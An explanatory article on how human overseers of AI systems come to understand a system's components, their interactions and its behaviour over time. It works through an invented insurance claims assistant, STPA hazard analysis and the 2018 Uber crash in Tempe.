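# How human overseers come to understand an AI system: its parts, their interactions and its behaviour over time

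## What it means to understand an AI system one oversees

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means assigning people, called overseers, to monitor an AI system while it is in use and to step in when it goes wrong. A senior radiologist who audits the findings of a scan-reading program is an overseer, and so is a manager who checks an automated ranking of job applicants. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines an overseer more narrowly, as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor the system, and in a position to intervene, so as to reduce its risks substantially.

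Human oversight of AI often fails. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which overseers missed wrong outputs, and others in which they introduced errors and biases. Some of these failures come from fatigue, time pressure or lack of authority. Others happen because overseers don't understand the system, and more rest or a better stop button won't prevent those.

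### The system and its parts

Most current systems are built around a *model*, a program whose behaviour comes from numerical values fitted to data during training. Ordinary software instead follows rules that a programmer wrote. A *prompt* is the text given to a language model. It contains the user's request and usually a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user may never see. A *tool* is other software that the model can call, such as a database search or a payment service. An *agent* is a model that works through a task in a loop, calling a tool, receiving the result and calling the next until the task ends. The *harness* is the software that runs the loop, gives the model its context and handles its outputs.

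In an invented example, an insurer runs a claims assistant. A language model reads each claim, looks up the customer's policy with a search tool, gets a fraud score from a second model and writes a decision. A fixed rule in the harness pays approved claims of up to 1,000 euros automatically and sends larger ones to a human claims handler.

Suppose someone at the insurer edits one line of the system prompt, replacing an instruction to ask the customer for missing papers with one to decide on whatever papers are there. The claims assistant now treats incomplete claims quite differently, even though the language model is exactly the same. An overseer who had studied only the model would have had no reason to expect this change.

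Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, make the same point about safety measures. A language model may be capable of unacceptable output but never produce it in use, because the system prompt forbids it, because further training on human ratings has suppressed it, or because the model rejects it in its chain of thought (reasoning text written before the answer). A user who gives the same model a different prompt or retrains it can undo the restraint. Manheim and Homewood conclude that for a reasoning model, the relevant system is the full reasoning model, not the underlying language model.

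Overseers therefore need to understand the *AI-enabled system*, which is one or more models in use together with the data, software, tools, rules and people connected to them. The system's boundary is partly a choice. Manheim and Homewood describe a factory line with a human quality inspector, whom managers can treat either as a separate check on the machine or as part of the same system. They leave the choice to management but want it documented, since it can affect how people manage the system. At the invented insurer, an overseer who draws the boundary around the software alone will not ask whether the claims handler reads the larger claims or just clicks through them.

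### Static and dynamic understanding

*Static understanding* is knowing a system's components, their purposes and limits, and how they interact at a given time. A component is a part that someone can describe, test or replace separately. Two components interact when the output or state of one changes what the other does. Someone with a static understanding of a central heating system knows that the boiler heats the water, a pump moves it through the radiators, and a thermostat in the hall switches the boiler on and off.

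*Dynamic understanding* is knowing how the system's behaviour responds to different kinds of change and how it shifts over time. In the same house, someone with dynamic understanding knows that a portable heater in the hall will leave the bedrooms cold, because the warm hall will make the thermostat switch the boiler off. They also know that the rooms take longer to warm up each winter as sludge builds up in the radiators.

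Both go into the overseer's *mental model*, the picture a person has of a system and uses to predict what it will do. Everyone who works with a system has one. It may be wrong or out of date, and the person often cannot tell.

A good grasp of the parts of a central heating system is nearly enough to make the prediction about the bedrooms. Knowing the parts of an AI-enabled system is less help in predicting its behaviour. A complete list of the invented claims assistant's components would not show how it treats a claim written in Portuguese, or one with a photograph of the wrong car; someone has to try it. But a person who knows only the behaviour may be able to predict a problem without knowing its cause. For example, a handler may have noticed that the assistant makes more mistakes on Mondays. If she does not know that a job on Sunday night reloads the policy database and sometimes fails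 halfway, she cannot say what would stop the mistakes, or whether a reload on a Wednesday would also cause them.

The distinction between static and dynamic is convenient, but it is not a settled standard. Gaube and colleagues use the terms differently. Their static model is the oversight architecture (who oversees what, and with which technology), and their dynamic model is the process by which information and interventions flow through it. The distinction is also unclear in places, since some interactions become apparent only when the system runs.

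### What overseers need to know, on four accounts

Manheim and Homewood observe that writers on oversight often take human understanding for granted. They start from the oversight of organisations, where the international governance standard ISO 37000 requires the person providing oversight to understand enough for it to be meaningful. They apply this requirement to AI systems, where understanding generally includes the system's inputs and outputs, its design and components, the interactions between its subsystems, and how it responds dynamically to different classes of change.

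Manheim and Homewood argue that all oversight depends on detecting failures. Auditing logs for past errors, for example, is useful only if the procedure can identify those errors. They add that human reviewers miss failures either because they are fallible or because they lack the understanding needed to recognise a given type of failure. A further review can catch a lapse of attention, but it will miss the failure again if the new reviewers also don't know what it looks like.

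A rough formula from the same paper shows this dependence. For settings with no better measure of supervision, Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying three rates: coverage × detection × remediation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that overseers look at 90% of the cases in which the claims assistant fails, recognise half of those failures, and correct 80% of the ones they recognise. The product is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36, so overseers correct about a third of all failures. Perfect remediation would raise this to 0.45. If no overseer can recognise a type of failure, the detection rate for it is zero and so is the product, however much the insurer spends on coverage and remediation.

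Manheim and Homewood argue by analogy and example, without experiments, and concede that the details will differ greatly between architectures. They also doubt that overseers can always gain this understanding. When language models change the code of a complex program, even the program's developers often don't understand the effects of a change, and Manheim and Homewood don't consider real-time oversight of such changes meaningful. They are hopeful about limited and well-understood systems.

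Military research on human control has produced a similar list. Boardman and McNeish's *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* restates six dimensions that Boardman and Butcher set out in earlier NATO work. Four concern freedom of choice, the ability to change the system's behaviour, the time to do so, and understanding of the situation in which the system operates. The other two are directly about understanding the system. "Sufficient system understanding" means understanding the system's state well enough to judge where its information comes from, how accurate that information is, and the rationale for its recommendations. The last dimension is the ability to predict how the system will behave in different circumstances, including how the physical and information environment will affect it.

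Prediction in this sense is close to dynamic understanding. System understanding in the NATO sense is narrower than static understanding, because it concerns the system's current state and not how its parts affect one another. The NATO work treats each dimension as a matter of degree. It also separates understanding from time, and an overseer can have one without the other. For example, an overseer who could work out in an afternoon why a payment is wrong is no help if the money leaves in a minute.

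Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, put understanding among four conditions that an overseer must meet to be effective:

- causal power, meaning that the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects;
- epistemic access, meaning sufficient knowledge of the situation in which they must decide;
- self-control, meaning that they can choose a course of action and carry it through;
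- fitting intentions, meaning that they want to reduce the risks.

Epistemic access includes knowing what the system is doing, which state it is in and what risks there are. It also includes knowing which interventions exist and what each would do, which Manheim and Homewood's list omits. At the invented insurer, an overseer might know every component of the claims assistant and still not know whether the stop button cancels payments already in the queue. Sterz and colleagues require only that overseers know enough to reduce the risks that matter in their setting, and do not specify how much is enough.

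The law is vaguer than any of these. Article 14(4) of the AI Act requires suppliers to provide a high-risk system to the organisation that uses it in a form that enables overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things: (a) "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system and monitor its operation to detect anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance; (b) remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output; (c) interpret the output correctly; (d) disregard or reverse an output; and (e) stop the system. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as consolidated on 27 July 2026.

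Sterz and colleagues match points (a) and (c) to epistemic access, and they find that point (a) can be read in many ways. They also note that paragraph 4 covers the interpretation of outputs but does not mention inputs, though an overseer who does not know what went into a decision is badly placed to judge it. They wrote before the Act's final adoption, but the five points read the same in the 2026 text. Paragraph 4 also does not mention interactions between components or explicitly require overseers to know how the system responds to change. One could read both into "limitations", and the phrase "unexpected performance" supports that reading, since overseers cannot find performance unexpected unless they already have an expectation of it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists proper understanding as a sub-requirement of effective oversight,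 so someone will eventually have to measure it.

### Explanation, familiarity and trust

An overseer may receive an explanation without understanding the system any better. Gaube and colleagues review work on explainable AI and on transparency, and conclude that neither guarantees meaningful understanding or reliable intervention. Their analysis of monitoring suggests that this is because the relevant information has to be available and the overseer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. Providing an explanation ensures, at most, that the information is available. Suppose the invented claims assistant prints, under a rejected claim, that the repair invoice predates the policy. The handler now has a reason for this rejection, which may or may not be the true one, but she hasn't learned what the assistant does when an invoice has no date or when the search tool fetches last year's policy.

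Working with a system for a long time teaches a person what it normally does, but much less about what it will do in conditions that have not yet come up. Baum and Laux point out that people who work inside a process they also oversee gain familiarity with it but may lose critical distance. An overseer who stands outside the process can lose some of that distance too. In one of their examples, an early-warning system in intensive care raises alerts on its own, and a hospital clinician supervises it and can override its priorities or adjust its alarm thresholds. After long use, the system's predictions have shaped the clinician's own sense of which patients are in danger, and this influence persists even when the clinician overrules an alert. The clinician may therefore know the system very well and still be poorly placed to spot a kind of danger that it consistently misses.

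Trust is a willingness to rely on the system, and people can have it with or without good grounds. Sterz and colleagues describe how it can erode understanding. When a system works well, it is rational for the overseer to turn to other tasks, and if nothing bad follows for a while, they may develop what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness". Too little trust is no better a sign of understanding, since overseers who overrate their own judgement override correct outputs. An overseer with a good mental model would trust the claims assistant with a claim for a cracked windscreen but not with a disputed flood claim. An overseer's general level of trust is weak evidence of whether they could tell the two apart.

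### Dekker's objection

All of this assumes that an overseer's understanding is real and can be present or absent before anything goes wrong. Sidney Dekker, who studies accidents and human error, has criticised a similar assumption about *situation awareness* (or situational awareness), a term common in aviation for a person's grasp of what is going on around them. In *The danger of losing situation awareness*, he calls its loss "nothing more than a post hoc judgment", because investigators know more about the situation than the people involved did at the time, and describe the difference as those people's deficiency. He also repeats the psychologist John Flach's warning that such explanations are circular. For example, an investigator says a pilot lost awareness because he was complacent, then cites the loss of awareness as evidence of his complacency.

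Dekker had made the broader case with Erik Hollnagel in *Human factors and folk models*, using complacency induced by automation as the example. They argue that such notions replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts, that no finding could refute them, and that people apply them to situations for which they were never meant. Other researchers in the field have defended situation awareness, pointing to many empirical studies and arguing that experimenters can define it in measurable terms.

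This disagreement affects how accidents are investigated. If handlers at the invented insurer approve forty fraudulent claims, an investigator can write that they lacked awareness and close the file. Dekker, in *Reconstructing human contribution to accidents*, would have the investigator ask why approving the claims made sense to the handlers at the time. Perhaps the screen showed a green tick beside every claim, and they had ninety seconds for each.

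Manheim and Homewood reject the view that situational awareness is constructed after the fact. They also reject the more radical claim that errors do not truly exist, which they say Dekker later partly withdrew. They use a distinction that Dekker himself takes from anthropology, between the "emic" view of people inside the events and the "etic" view of an outside observer. They say the emic view helps in understanding what happened but does not replace the etic view. On their account, a failure has occurred when someone has violated governance or ethical standards, or when real harm has followed, whatever the participants thought. They agree with Dekker that talk of complacency is often an excuse for not admitting that safety and operational goals conflict, and that more automation will not remove the need for oversight.

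The reply is right that a valid claim the insurer wrongly refused is a failure even if no one ever looks back at it. But Dekker's charge of circularity is more about how failures are explained than whether they exist, and it holds wherever the accident is the only evidence that the overseer did not understand the system. Gathering evidence beforehand avoids this circularity. In a prediction test, for instance, the overseer must say what the system will do in a given case before seeing the result. A wrong prediction shows a gap in understanding without an accident to bias the judgement.

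### Four questions for an overseer

An overseer who understands a system can answer four questions about it before anything has gone wrong. The answers below are for the hypothetical claims assistant.

- *What is it made of?* Two models, a system prompt, a search tool, a policy database, a payment rule and a claims handler, each with known limits. The fraud model, for example, has seen only motor claims.
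- *What affects what?* A high fraud score makes the language model ask for more papers, so a fault in the fraud model shows up as slow claims and not as wrong ones. The payment rule depends on the amount alone and takes no account of the fraud score.
- *What will it do if this changes?* If the insurer raises the limit for automatic payment from 1,000 to 2,000 euros, the handler sees fewer claims, and approvals between the two amounts go out with no human having read them.
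- *How would I notice a failure?* Customers complain when the assistant wrongly refuses a claim. Hardly anyone complains about being paid too much, so overpayments will stay invisible until someone draws a sample of the automatic payments and checks them by hand.

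## Deciding what the overseer has to know

An overseer could ask these four questions about every part of a system and never finish. Most of the answers would not affect the overseer's decisions. One way to find the ones that would is to start from the harms the system could cause.

Suppose the invented insurer has rebuilt its claims assistant, which now handles 500 claims a day. An intake classifier, which is a small model, labels each claim as motor, home or travel. A search index finds the relevant passages in the customer's policy documents. A language model, bought from another company, reads the claim and the passages and drafts a decision. A fixed rule holds any payment above 2,000 euros until a human releases it. All other drafts take effect at once, and ten minutes later a payment tool sends any money due. The insurer has one overseer for the whole system.

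### From harms to questions

The insurer first lists harms, each specific enough that someone could say what would prevent or repair it. For example, "the assistant pays for a loss that the policy does not cover" is specific enough, but "the assistant makes bad decisions" is too vague.

For each harm, the insurer then lists the decisions the overseer can make. She can cancel an uncovered payment in the ten minutes before the money leaves, or try to recover it afterwards. If none of her decisions could prevent or repair a harm, teaching her more about the system won't help, and the insurer has to change the system.

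The next step is to identify the information each decision requires. The insurer can do this with *goal-directed task analysis*, a method from research on situation awareness (SA). In *Determining SA Requirements*, Endsley describes it as an analysis of the goals a person must accomplish, the decisions they must make to achieve them, and the information those decisions need.

Endsley and Rodgers (1994), in *Situation Awareness Information Requirements for En Route Air Traffic Control*, applied the method to controllers who guide aircraft between airports. They interviewed eight experienced controllers, compared the answers with videotapes of simulated traffic, and sent the draft to all eight for correction. One branch of the result starts with the goal of avoiding conflicts, which has the subgoal of separating aircraft, which raises the question of whether the vertical separation between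 two aircraft meets the limit. To answer it, a controller needs the current vertical distance and the projected distance along the route. These depend on each aircraft's altitude, assigned altitude and rate of climb, and on how accurate the altitude reading is.

The method sorts information into three levels: perceiving the facts, comprehending what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. A list of only the facts doesn't cover much of what goes wrong. Endsley and Rodgers cite an earlier study of controllers' errors in which 14% involved misidentifying information on the radar display and 47% involved using the displayed data inappropriately.

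For the invented claims assistant, part of the analysis might look like this:

| Harm | Decision | Question | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant pays for a loss the policy does not cover | Cancel the payment within ten minutes | Did the policy in force on the day of the loss cover it? | Date and cause of the loss; the policy itself |
| The assistant refuses a valid claim | Reverse the refusal | Did the language model have all the relevant papers? | What the customer sent; the passages the search index returned |
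| One fault spoils many claims | Send one type of claim to human handlers | What do the wrong decisions have in common, and how many more will follow today? | Errors by claim type and date; recent changes to any component |

The first row requires the policy itself because a summary written by the assistant could contain the mistake the overseer is looking for. In the University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019), John McDermid argues that an overseer needs time, knowledge and skill to intervene, and that the knowledge should be available independently of the system. Someone whose only source is the system may end up simply clicking "OK", whereas a judge who receives a recommended prison sentence can consult case law.

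Goal-directed task analysis has limits when the insurer applies it to AI. Endsley and Rodgers listed what controllers would ideally like to know, without ranking the goals, and deliberately left out fixed knowledge such as rules and procedures. For an overseer of AI, that omits most of static understanding. The method also relies on people with years of experience in the job, and nobody has that experience with a new AI system. The insurer can ask its claims handlers how claims go wrong, but they don't know how the assistant fails.

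*Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (2025) offers a way to restore the fixed knowledge. Its method starts from gaps in who is responsible for what, assigns each goal to someone, and identifies what might prevent them from achieving it. The results become requirements, some for the interface and other technical features, and the rest for procedures, training and policy. At the insurer, the overseer's screen should show the date of the loss. She should learn in training that the search index holds no policies older than ten years, since no single claim would prompt her to ask about it.

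### The time budget

Time is the most obvious obstacle. If the overseer needs 4 minutes to check a claim, checking all 500 of a day's claims takes 2,000 minutes. One person works about 420 minutes a day, enough to check 105 claims, or 21% of them. Checking every claim would take nearly five people.

The overseer can check a smaller share of the claims that no human would otherwise see. Suppose the 2,000-euro rule holds 60 payments a day for review. Checking those takes 240 minutes and leaves 180 minutes, enough to check 45 of the other 440 claims, or about 10%.

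Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave twelve people with grading experience 20 minutes to oversee an AI system that had graded student answers. The two exercises had 41 answers each, which left under 15 seconds an answer. Most participants began by regrading every answer themselves and comparing the marks. They found this unachievable, and many found it frustrating. On reflection, they preferred to check a subset and to look for errors by learning where the AI was strong and weak. Some also wanted a clearer account of their role, and one participant thought more information about the system would have made the shift from grading to overseeing easier.

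The study was small and did not measure whether checking a subset caught more errors. Participants in all four groups wanted to check extreme cases, such as answers with zero or full marks, because they expected the AI to do worse there, but they could have been wrong. An overseer who checks every decision only needs to know what a correct one looks like, but an overseer who can check 21% also needs to know where the incorrect ones are likely to be. A random sample of outputs avoids relying on guesses, although a small one will miss rare errors.

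### Writing down the method of supervision

The insurer now has a list of questions and an estimate of how much checking is possible. Manheim and Homewood provide a form for recording each method of supervision, with seven fields. Here it is for one method at the invented insurer:

| Field | Entry for the claims assistant |
|---|---|
| Name of the method | Overseer's check of automatic payments |
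| Time-scope and type | In-flight (while the system is running); human control |
| Purpose and risks mitigated | Payments of up to 2,000 euros for losses the policy does not cover |
| Human involvement | One overseer checks selected claims and can cancel a payment |
| Feasibility conditions | She opens the claim within six minutes of the decision; she can see the policy itself; cancelling works until the money leaves |
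| Failure modes | Claims arrive too fast; she stops reading closely; she does not recognise the type of error |
| Review plan | Every three months, and after any change to a component |

Feasibility conditions are the assumptions an oversight method needs in order to work, and any of them may stop being true. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a self-driving car whose oversight assumes that a passenger can take over in heavy rain. That oversight fails if someone uses the car to transport children, even though the car has not changed.

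The six-minute condition comes from what Manheim and Homewood call a speed mismatch, where harm occurs before a person can understand the problem and react. The payment goes out after ten minutes and a check takes four, so the overseer has to start within six. If two other claims are ahead of this one, she finishes checking it after twelve minutes, when the payment has already gone out.

If people cannot act in time, McDermid would have the organisation either establish confidence in the system before using it or build in an automatic off switch that it has good reason to trust. Stock exchanges, for example, automatically suspend trading in a share when its price leaves a set range. The insurer could stop all automatic payments when the hourly total passes a limit, or lengthen the ten-minute delay. A longer delay would give the overseer more time for each claim, but it would not increase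 the number she can check in a day.

### Different roles, different knowledge

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers. In the *real-time layer*, an overseer watches individual outputs and corrects or stops them before they do harm. In the *systemic layer*, someone watches how the system performs across many cases and can have it retrained or redesigned. In the *compliance layer*, someone makes sure the organisation meets its legal and contractual obligations.

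In one example, an AI system transcribes recorded job interviews and scores each applicant's fit from 0 to 100%. Poor audio causes transcription errors, especially when English is not the applicant's first language, and these errors can lower the score. The hiring manager, in the real-time layer, has a tool that measures audio quality and transcription errors, and can ignore an applicant's score. A technician in the systemic layer tracks how scores shift between groups of applicants and can stop the scoring. Compliance officers judge whether a reported difference is unfair, so they need to know more about discrimination rules than about the transcription software.

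The same division applies to claims. Suppose the assistant refuses 10% of claims from customers over 70 in January and 14% in June. A person checking single claims needs to know the policy terms and the usual errors of each component, and may find each refusal plausible. A person watching months of data can see the rise, but needs to know what else could explain it, such as a travel policy the insurer began selling to older customers in March. That person still can't tell whether a particular customer deserved the money without opening the claim.

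These layers are roles, and one person may fill several. If the insurer's only overseer spends an hour a day on trends, she has time to check 90 claims instead of 105. If several people divide the work, responsibility may become diffuse, a risk Gaube and colleagues found with two designated overseers in the hiring case. The insurer should therefore name the person who has to answer each question on its list.

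### How deep the understanding must go

A driver can keep to the speed limit by reading the speedometer, without knowing how the engine works. Some people think overseers can work the same way, as long as they have reliable indicators and know what to do when one moves out of range. Others think an overseer who does not know how the system works cannot recognise an unfamiliar failure.

Military research gives some support to both. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2025) gives the example of a driver who enters a destination and lets a navigation system choose the route. The driver only needs to understand how the system behaves, not how neural networks work, because the roads are familiar and the system obeys basic traffic rules.

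Their contrasting example is a fictional drone that uses a photograph to hunt a person. Its operator would have to know what it does when bystanders surround the target, when someone else looks similar, or when the face is partly hidden. Van Diggelen and colleagues think an operator is unlikely to know this, and conclude that people could not adequately control such a weapon. The cases differ in whether the person can predict the system's behaviour in the conditions it will meet. An organisation can also make prediction easier by restricting the system. One real weapon in their paper searches for radar stations for at most two hours, so its user has to anticipate only what happens in that time.

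The argument for knowing the mechanism comes from Manheim and Homewood's point that further review does not help when every reviewer lacks the same understanding. They mention the speedometer only as an aid to oversight, but it can also mislead a driver who doesn't know how it works. A speedometer usually calculates speed from how fast the wheels turn, so a car fitted with larger tyres goes faster than the dial shows. A driver who knows this can expect the error before setting off.

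The claims assistant could fail in a similar way. Suppose the overseer watches the share of refused claims, normally about 10%, and the search index stops loading new policy documents. The assistant then judges claims by last year's terms, refusing some valid ones and paying some that are no longer covered. If the two kinds of error roughly balance, the share stays near 10%. An overseer who knows that the language model depends on the documents the index returns has a reason to check their dates.

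She might also find the problem without that knowledge, by comparing a few decisions with the current policies. Overseers can therefore discover an unfamiliar failure without understanding the mechanism if someone can check the right answer independently. But she would not learn from the comparison which other claims are affected, or that reloading the index would fix them. Where the right answer is disputed or takes years to become clear, she has to rely much more on knowing how the system works.

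Indicators are enough when the type of failure is known, the indicator does not depend on the part that may fail, and the right response is the same whatever the cause. A limit on total hourly payments meets these conditions, since stopping the payments is right whether the cause is fraud or a software fault. The overseer needs to understand the mechanism when the system enters new conditions or when the right response depends on the cause. For example, a rise in wrong refusals might call for reloading the search index, correcting the intake classifier or going back to an earlier language model.

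For most of these decisions, the overseer needs to know the system's parts and how they affect one another, but not the numerical values inside the language model. The depth she needs can vary by question, and comprehension audits, which test what overseers have understood, distinguish three depths. For each question on the list, the insurer can ask what the overseer would do differently if she knew the cause. If she would do nothing differently, a good indicator is enough.

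## Mapping the parts and their interactions

In the example of the stale search index, the overseer knew where to look because she knew that the language model depends on the index. She can learn about such dependencies from a map of the system, a drawing or set of tables that shows the components and what passes between them. To make one, the insurer sets the system's boundary, lists the components, draws the flows between them, and writes down what each component needs from the others.

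### Making the map

The insurer has to choose the boundary, just as the factory's managers did with their quality inspector. A workable rule is to include everything the insurer can change and that could cause or prevent one of the harms on its list. Customers, garages and banks stay outside, but the insurer notes what the system needs from them, such as a date on every repair invoice.

The boundary should also include the means of oversight. Gaube and colleagues describe a *task layer*, where the work happens, and an *oversight layer* around it, each with its own people, technology and organisation. In their hospital example, the task layer includes a tool that looks for bleeding in head scans and the clinicians who use it. The oversight layer includes software that flags possible misdiagnoses, a senior radiologist, and the time available for reviews. At the invented insurer, the overseer's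 screen is a component that can fail like any other. If it refreshes every fifteen minutes, some payments will go out before she can see them.

Next, the insurer lists the components. Each has an owner, who decides on changes to it, and a version or date.

| Component | Owner | Version or date | What must be true for it to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake classifier | Data team | 2.3 | Each claim is of one type |
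| Search index | Data team | Reloaded 4 October | The classifier's label is right |
| Language model | Outside supplier | June release | The passages it receives are from the policy in force |
| System prompt | Claims department | Revision 41 | The model receives every paper the customer sent |
| Payment rule | Finance | 7 | One claim leads to one payment |
| Payment tool | Finance | 3.1 | An earlier step has checked the amount |
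| Overseer's screen | Claims department | 1.8 | Someone is watching it |

The system prompt has its own row because someone can edit it without changing the model. Overseers can fill in some of the model's row from the supplier's documents. The last column is the hardest to complete, since people who build a component often take its conditions for granted. It helps to ask each owner what could make their component go wrong even if nobody changed it.

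The insurer then draws three kinds of arrow between the components. Data arrows show what information goes where, such as policy passages going from the search index to the language model. Authority arrows show which component can make another act or stop it. For example, the overseer can cancel a payment and the language model can start one, though perhaps nobody at the insurer has thought of the model as having authority over money. Feedback arrows show how the result of an action is reported back to a component or person. If a bank returns a payment because the account has closed, an arrow should lead from the bank to a person who can deal with the returned payment.

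Finally, someone follows a few real claims through the system and corrects the drawing wherever a claim took a different route.

### Two payments of 1,500 euros

Suppose a customer claims 3,000 euros for storm damage and sends two invoices for 1,500 euros each, one for the roof and one for the ceiling. The policy covers both. The language model settles each invoice with a separate payment, and ten minutes later the payment tool sends the money without any human having read the claim.

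Every component met its specification. The model settled a valid claim for the right amount, the payment rule holds any payment above 2,000 euros, and the payment tool sent what the model had approved. But the insurer wanted a human to read every *settlement* above 2,000 euros. The rule checks individual *payments*, so it is certain to catch those settlements only when each claim leads to one payment.

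Someone testing the components one at a time would find nothing wrong. The overseer probably wouldn't notice either, because the only visible sign would be fewer held payments, which would look like a quiet week. The insurer can use the map to find the fault in advance by checking which component makes each entry in the table's last column true. The payment rule depends on each claim having only one payment, but nothing in the model, the system prompt or the payment tool enforces that limit.

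The insurer can fix this by having the rule add up all payments on a claim. The fix works only if each loss leads to a single claim, so someone has to check that as well.

### Control structures and unsafe control actions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a systematic way to look for such faults. It treats safety as a problem of control, in which an accident can happen without any component breaking. Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain how to use it on real projects in *STPA Handbook*. Thomas (2020) writes in *STPA Introduction* that it can help to anticipate causes including software and human error, flawed assumptions, missing design requirements and interactions between systems.

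In the first of STPA's four steps, analysts define the purpose of the analysis, including the system boundary, the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a state of the system that its designers could eliminate or control. At the invented insurer, a loss might be paying for damage the policy does not cover, and a hazard might be a large settlement waiting to go out without anyone reading it.

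The analysts then draw the *control structure*. The Finnish research centre VTT defines this as a hierarchy of the commands and feedback that a system's elements send each other, with those that have more authority nearer the top. Commands run down and feedback runs up. The insurer's overseer is near the top, the payment rule and the language model are below her, and the payment tool is below them.

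Anything that issues commands is a controller, and every controller has a *process model*, its information about the state of what it controls. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, explains that controllers use this model to choose their actions, and that accidents often occur when it is incorrect. A human controller's process model is part of their mental model. The payment rule's process model is a single number, the amount of the payment it is checking, so the rule could not catch the storm claim.

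In the third step, the analysts go through each command and ask how it could be unsafe. Thomas gives four kinds of unsafe control action:

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example at the invented insurer |
|---|---|
| A controller does not give a command that safety requires | The payment rule does not hold a settlement of 3,000 euros |
| A controller gives an unsafe command | The language model orders a payment for a loss the policy does not cover |
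| A controller gives a safe command too early or too late | The overseer cancels a payment after the money has left |
| A controller stops a command too soon or applies it too long | The overseer suspends automatic payments but resumes them before the search index has finished reloading |

The last step is to work out how each unsafe action could happen. The late cancellation could result from the slow screen, a queue of other claims, or an overseer who believes that cancelling works until midnight. Each cause needs a different remedy.

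STPA is harder to apply to AI systems than to a valve or a brake because it begins from a list of possible commands. The claims assistant's list is short because the payment tool accepts only an amount and an account number. But if the insurer gave the language model a tool for writing and running programs, nobody could list everything the model might do with it. Analysts would have to group the possible actions by effect, such as "changes a customer's record", and would be more likely to miss some.

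Researchers have extended STPA to self-adaptive software, which changes its own settings while it runs. The extended method looks for causes of harm both in the part that does the work and in the part that changes its settings. An analyst who drew both as a single box could overlook a fault in the second part.

A related procedure focuses on the points where people and AI systems interact. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions*, give the human and the AI system separate lanes in a diagram and mark each place where one passes something to the other. They ask how the person might use the system's output in a way the designer did not intend, and how the output might fail, for instance by changing sharply after a small change in the input. They then trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

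Larwood and colleagues invented an example in which an AI system recommends a landing order to an air traffic controller, who cannot make sense of it in the time available. They trace this failure forwards to its effects and backwards to its causes. The controller may start to ignore all recommendations, or follow them without understanding them. The cause may be unusual data, or an order that changes whenever the data change slightly. Larwood and colleagues worked through this example on paper and did not test whether their procedure finds more failures than others do.

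### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car controlled by Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo with a human operator in the driver's seat. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software reported no sensor or system failures during the trip.

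Volvo had equipped the car with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both able to detect pedestrians, but they switched off whenever Uber's software took control. Uber and Volvo considered Volvo's systems incompatible with Uber's because their radars used the same frequencies, so signals from one could be misinterpreted by the other, and because the brake module could not prioritize one set of braking commands over another. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

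When Uber's software detected an emergency, it also held back the brakes for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber had added this pause, called *action suppression*, because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The software did not alert the operator when the pause began. If the permitted braking could not prevent a collision after the pause, the software would sound an alert and slow the car gradually. It would not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

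Uber also capped braking at 7 metres per second squared and let it increase by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. A car travelling at a steady speed would therefore need 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach the cap. The software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, so the car could not have reached the cap in time even without the pause.

It recognised the emergency so late because of how classification affected path prediction. The software predicted an object's path from its likely goal and its *tracking history*, the record of where it had been. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would usually get the goal of following that lane. Whenever the software changed an object's classification, it discarded the tracking history. An object it classified as "other" also had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. The NTSB reconstructed the sequence:

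| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
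| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

The software detected the woman more than four seconds before it recognised the emergency, but it kept losing the record of her movement. It never classified her as a pedestrian. It also had no way to assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk, so even if it had classified her correctly, it could have predicted her path only by tracking her continuously as a pedestrian.

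Uber relied on the operator to cover these gaps. She had to watch the road and the software, keep her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake, record unusual events on a tablet, and take over in an emergency. Until the autumn of 2017, a second person in the car had recorded events. On the night of the crash, the operator's phone was streaming a television show. She looked down for about five of the last six seconds and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to respond. It also found that Uber contributed to the crash through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and a lack of measures against complacency.

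A map of the car and its operation would have shown at least four links:

- Switching on Uber's software switches off Volvo's warning and emergency braking.
- A change of classification erases the history that path prediction needs.
- The one-second pause leaves the emergency to the operator, but no signal tells her that it has begun.
- A camera films the operator, but supervisors rarely watch the video, so the company seldom learns whether she is paying attention.

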